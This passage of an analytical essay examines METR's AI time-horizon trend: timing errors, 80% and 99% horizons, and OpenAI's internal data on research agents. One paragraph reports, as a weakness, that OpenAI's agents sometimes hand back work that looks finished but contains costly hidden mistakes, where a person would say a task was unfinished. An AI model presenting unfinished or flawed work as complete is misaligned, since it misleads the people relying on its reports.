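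Errors in the human times affect horizons much more than they affect doubling times. If every task takes people twice as long as recorded, every horizon doubles, and the line on a logarithmic chart moves up without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Even if one system's horizon rose by 28% and another's by 47%, the gap between them would change by only a fifth of a doubling, while the gap between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 is more than six doublings.

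An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. Suppose METR's one-hour tasks really take an hour, but its 16-hour tasks would take a typical professional 24. Systems that went from the one-hour tasks to the 16-hour tasks would have gained 4.6 doublings instead of four, so the true doubling time would be 13% shorter. This could happen if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data from METR. If the 16-hour tasks really take 12 hours, the true doubling time is 12% longer. The longest recorded times tend to be overestimates, which would also make the true doubling time longer.

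METR's January suite had only five measured human times for tasks of eight hours or more, one fewer than the original suite. The November suite extends to longer tasks, and Newsroom America describes their human times as estimates.

The step model with $k = 2$ can be right only if the times for the long tasks are badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour tasks would really have to take people less than two hours, and GPT-6 Astra's tasks of a working week about two and a half hours. The longest times would then be 16 times too high, while the short tasks were timed correctly. Timing errors that large are very unlikely, so Harth's better objection is to METR's choice of tasks.

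## Whether the trend holds for high reliability and hard-to-check work

METR measures its 50% horizons on tasks that a computer can score. Harth's claim is about reliable steps, and he expects the most trouble where answers are hard to check. The horizon could therefore keep doubling while reliability, or performance on work that needs judgment, improves much more slowly.

### The 80% horizon

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at about the same rate. In METR's logistic curve, the gap depends only on the steepness $\beta$. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so

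$$h_{80} = \frac{h_{50}}{4^{1/\beta}}$$

If $\beta$ is the same for every system, the horizons at all thresholds double together. But $\beta$ seemed to fall during 2025. The table's figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and those for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. All are from METR's original suite.

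| System | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 92 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 min | 27 min | 10.7 |

The 50% horizon tripled in seven months, while the 80% horizon rose by five minutes and then by two. Anyone looking only at the 80% times could have concluded that reliable work was growing by small, shrinking amounts. In August 2025, a reader replying to tdo took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, which put that horizon at four hours by the end of the year.

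Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026, according to *The Real World vs the Graphs* by the technology writer Ramez Naam. That is nine times the figure for Claude Opus 4.5, or about six times using the 42 minutes that Kwa gives in a later analysis for what he thinks is the same model. Between o3 and Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon grew twelvefold in about a year and the 50% horizon at least tenfold. The apparent stall was probably at least partly noise. Failures on a few short tasks can inflate a 50% horizon, and they also lower the 80% one.

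### Why nobody has a good 99% horizon

In May 2026, after METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% reliability is a low bar and that no data exist at 95% or 99%. One could estimate time horizons at those levels from a fitted curve, but the estimates would depend almost entirely on the choice of curve. The next table gives these estimates for a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, using METR's logistic curve with an 80% horizon a fifth as long, and the two hazard-rate curves that Ord compared with METR's data.

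| Success rate | Logistic curve | Constant hazard rate | Falling hazard rate ($\kappa = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 h | 12 h | 12 h |
| 80% | 2 h 24 min | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min |
| 95% | 24 min | 53 min | 9 min |
| 99% | 3.5 min | 10 min | 37 seconds |

At 80% the curves differ by a factor of two, and at 99% by a factor of 17.

Measuring the 99% horizon directly would take far more tasks. If a system completes 30 different tasks of the same length without a failure, its true success rate could still be as low as 90%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 99%, it would have to complete about 300 tasks of that length without a failure, but METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks of all lengths. Running each task more often helps little, since repeated runs mostly give the same result. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors, because no system can reach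 99% if one task in fifty has a faulty scoring program or leaves out a necessary instruction.

### Moss's objection to the 80% values

Even the 80% horizons are in dispute. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss claims that they are about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose a system has 4 to 1 odds of success on a typical one-hour task, nine times better odds on an easy one and nine times worse on a hard one. Its success rates are then 80%, 97% and 31%, which average 69%. One hour is therefore its 80% horizon for typical tasks, but its 80% horizon for tasks picked at random is shorter. The same spread in difficulty doesn't change the 50% horizon, because the success rates would be 50%, 90% and 10%, which average 50%.

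Moss estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon is 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones, while METR's figure is 15 minutes. He thinks the random-task figure is the one that matters in practice, and METR's staff agree. But Kwa replied that METR's method already comes close to measuring it, because METR fits the curve to all runs at each length, easy and hard tasks together. Moss conceded that he was wrong to say METR measures typical tasks, though he doesn't think its method measures random ones properly either.

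A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspects that Moss's horizons are so short because he pooled tasks that people had completed with tasks whose times were only estimated. Errors in the estimates then look like differences in difficulty. Moss accepted that this could explain the gap and said that 80% horizons currently depend heavily on the starting assumptions.

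A factor of ten would change the length of the 80% horizon but not its doubling time. Moss says this difference delays forecasts by at most about a year, but his own steady-growth forecast for reaching a one-month horizon at 80% moves by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030.

### Are people any more reliable?

Marcus grants that METR's 80% chart has the same general shape as its 50% chart, so his objection to the 50% bar is mainly that it is too low. How much this matters depends on whether someone checks the output. One of his readers pointed out that a system that works half the time is very useful to a programmer who reviews everything and discards the failures, but disastrous if its work goes straight to customers.

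People also fail more often on longer tasks. The people in METR's study succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and the curve Ord reports for them falls to about 2% at a working month. An AI system that succeeded half the time on month-long tasks would therefore be far more reliable than they were.

One could instead ask up to what length an AI system is more reliable than people. With Ord's curves ($\kappa = 0.6$ for AI systems and 0.37 for people), a system with a 50% horizon of $h$ hours matches people at the length $t$ for which

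$$\left(\frac{t}{h}\right)^{0.6} = \left(\frac{t}{1.5}\right)^{0.37}$$

GPT-5 matches people on tasks up to about 4.5 hours long, and Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks up to about 31 hours. Each time a model's 50% horizon doubles, this length grows sixfold, so progress by this standard is much faster than on METR's chart. But the people were new to each project, and someone working on their own code would do better. If people's 50% horizon were three hours instead of one and a half, GPT-5 would match them only on tasks up to an hour and a half long.

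The comparison also treats all failures alike. A person who can't finish a task usually says so. OpenAI's agents sometimes return work that looks finished but contains mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The fact that people make mistakes too is a good reason not to demand a 99% success rate on month-long tasks, but it doesn't make a 50% rate reliable.

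### Tasks that need judgment

METR has long acknowledged that its tasks are unlike most work. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes its list of differences. A computer scores every task, no task involves other agents, few require the system to economise on a limited resource, and few penalise a single mistake. The last difference matters for the step model because a bad step does more damage when nobody can undo it.

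In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that call for judgment. In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Scoring an argument is close to pure thought assessment, so Harth's theory predicts that language models will struggle with it.

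Models may still be improving at such work despite these results. METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Newsroom America doesn't explain how a design can be above the bar and still not useful, but a design may need to be better than the bar requires to be useful. Two verbal grades a year apart are consistent with every growth curve in this debate. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

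Developers find it harder to train models for hard-to-check work, because reinforcement learning requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded. Where checking is easy, AI systems have completed tasks well beyond their measured time horizons. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member notes that by February 2026 agents had imperfectly built a browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications. Either would take a person weeks or months. A single time horizon can't describe both these projects and the failed evaluation designs.

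### Research inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports how often the company's agents succeeded at tasks its own researchers gave them from January to July. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose at each task length, but researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

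In a follow-up of 18 November, also titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI reports that the success rate of agents working on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The two rates for each month are enough to draw METR's logistic curve if we treat the tasks as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale.

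| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon for real research work is far below METR's figure of about a working week but has grown almost as fast. The 80% horizon has hardly changed, because success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length.

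The 80% figures lie far outside the range of the two groups, so they are fragile. If agents had done worse on the longer tasks in October, succeeding on only 30% of them, the implied 80% horizon would have more than doubled, from 16 minutes to 36. Success rates on shorter tasks would give a steadier estimate.

### Naam's comparison

On 20 November, Naam argued that OpenAI's data and a similar chart from Google contradict METR's trend. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. He calculates that extrapolating METR's trend gives horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, and that the gap is growing. He had already adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

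Naam compares these horizons with estimates he gets by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into 80% horizons, at about five points per doubling. His estimates are almost nine hours for OpenAI's models and about six for Google's. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Mythos Preview, which is 15 times his figure for OpenAI.

Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in whose time is counted. METR times newcomers to a project, and Naam mentions an estimate that experts may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long its own researchers would take, a tenfold difference would reduce his ratios to about three and four. He also acknowledges that *AI 2027* had warned of a gap between benchmark times and real ones. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI accepts that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's,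 which it considers easier and more verifiable.

Impossible tasks also lower an 80% horizon much more than a 50% one. Suppose nobody can do 15% of the tasks researchers hand over. An agent then has to complete 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. With $\beta = 1$, this cuts the 80% horizon by 75% but the 50% horizon by only 30%, so the size of Naam's adjustment matters a great deal.

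Naam's claim about growth rests on little data. He compares June with October, which is five monthly points at most, and Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show growth. OpenAI's earlier series can't simply be added, because it counted tasks in which researchers had stepped in, and because OpenAI changed its method in November. The tasks also change over time. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. The researchers may have learned what agents are good at, which would exaggerate progress, or begun to trust agents with harder work, which would hide some of it.

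Still, Naam is right that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to how long an agent can do real research unsupervised. The gap between benchmarks and real research may also be widening at 50% reliability. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At five points per doubling, horizons should have doubled every 3.7 months, somewhat faster than the five months calculated above. With data from only two dates, the difference could be noise.

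### What OpenAI's figures leave out

Success varies more across kinds of work than task length alone would suggest. Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor training runs and 72% of technical questions, but on only 29% of requests to build environments for training and evaluating models and 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. This doesn't match Harth's ordering very well, since code is usually easier to check than an answer to a question. The coding tasks may have been longer, though, and leaving out uncertain outcomes removes much of the work that is hardest to judge. In the September report, high-level planning also made up a minimal share of agents' output.

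The only evidence about new ideas is what researchers say. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one researcher said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had identified key insights. Another said his own idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Those who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. Infobae reports complaints that agents lack "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing.

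None of these series shows the fixed increments that Harth expects. METR's 80% horizon looked a little like that during 2025, until it jumped from under an hour to four hours. OpenAI's 80% horizon may be growing slowly enough to fit the step model. But the simplest version of that model, with a constant error rate per step, keeps the 80% horizon at a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so it can't explain why the 50% horizon would double in five months while the 80% horizon barely rises. On work that needs judgment, where Harth's prediction is most plausible, AI performs much worse, though it has improved somewhat, and nobody has measured it often enough to draw a curve.
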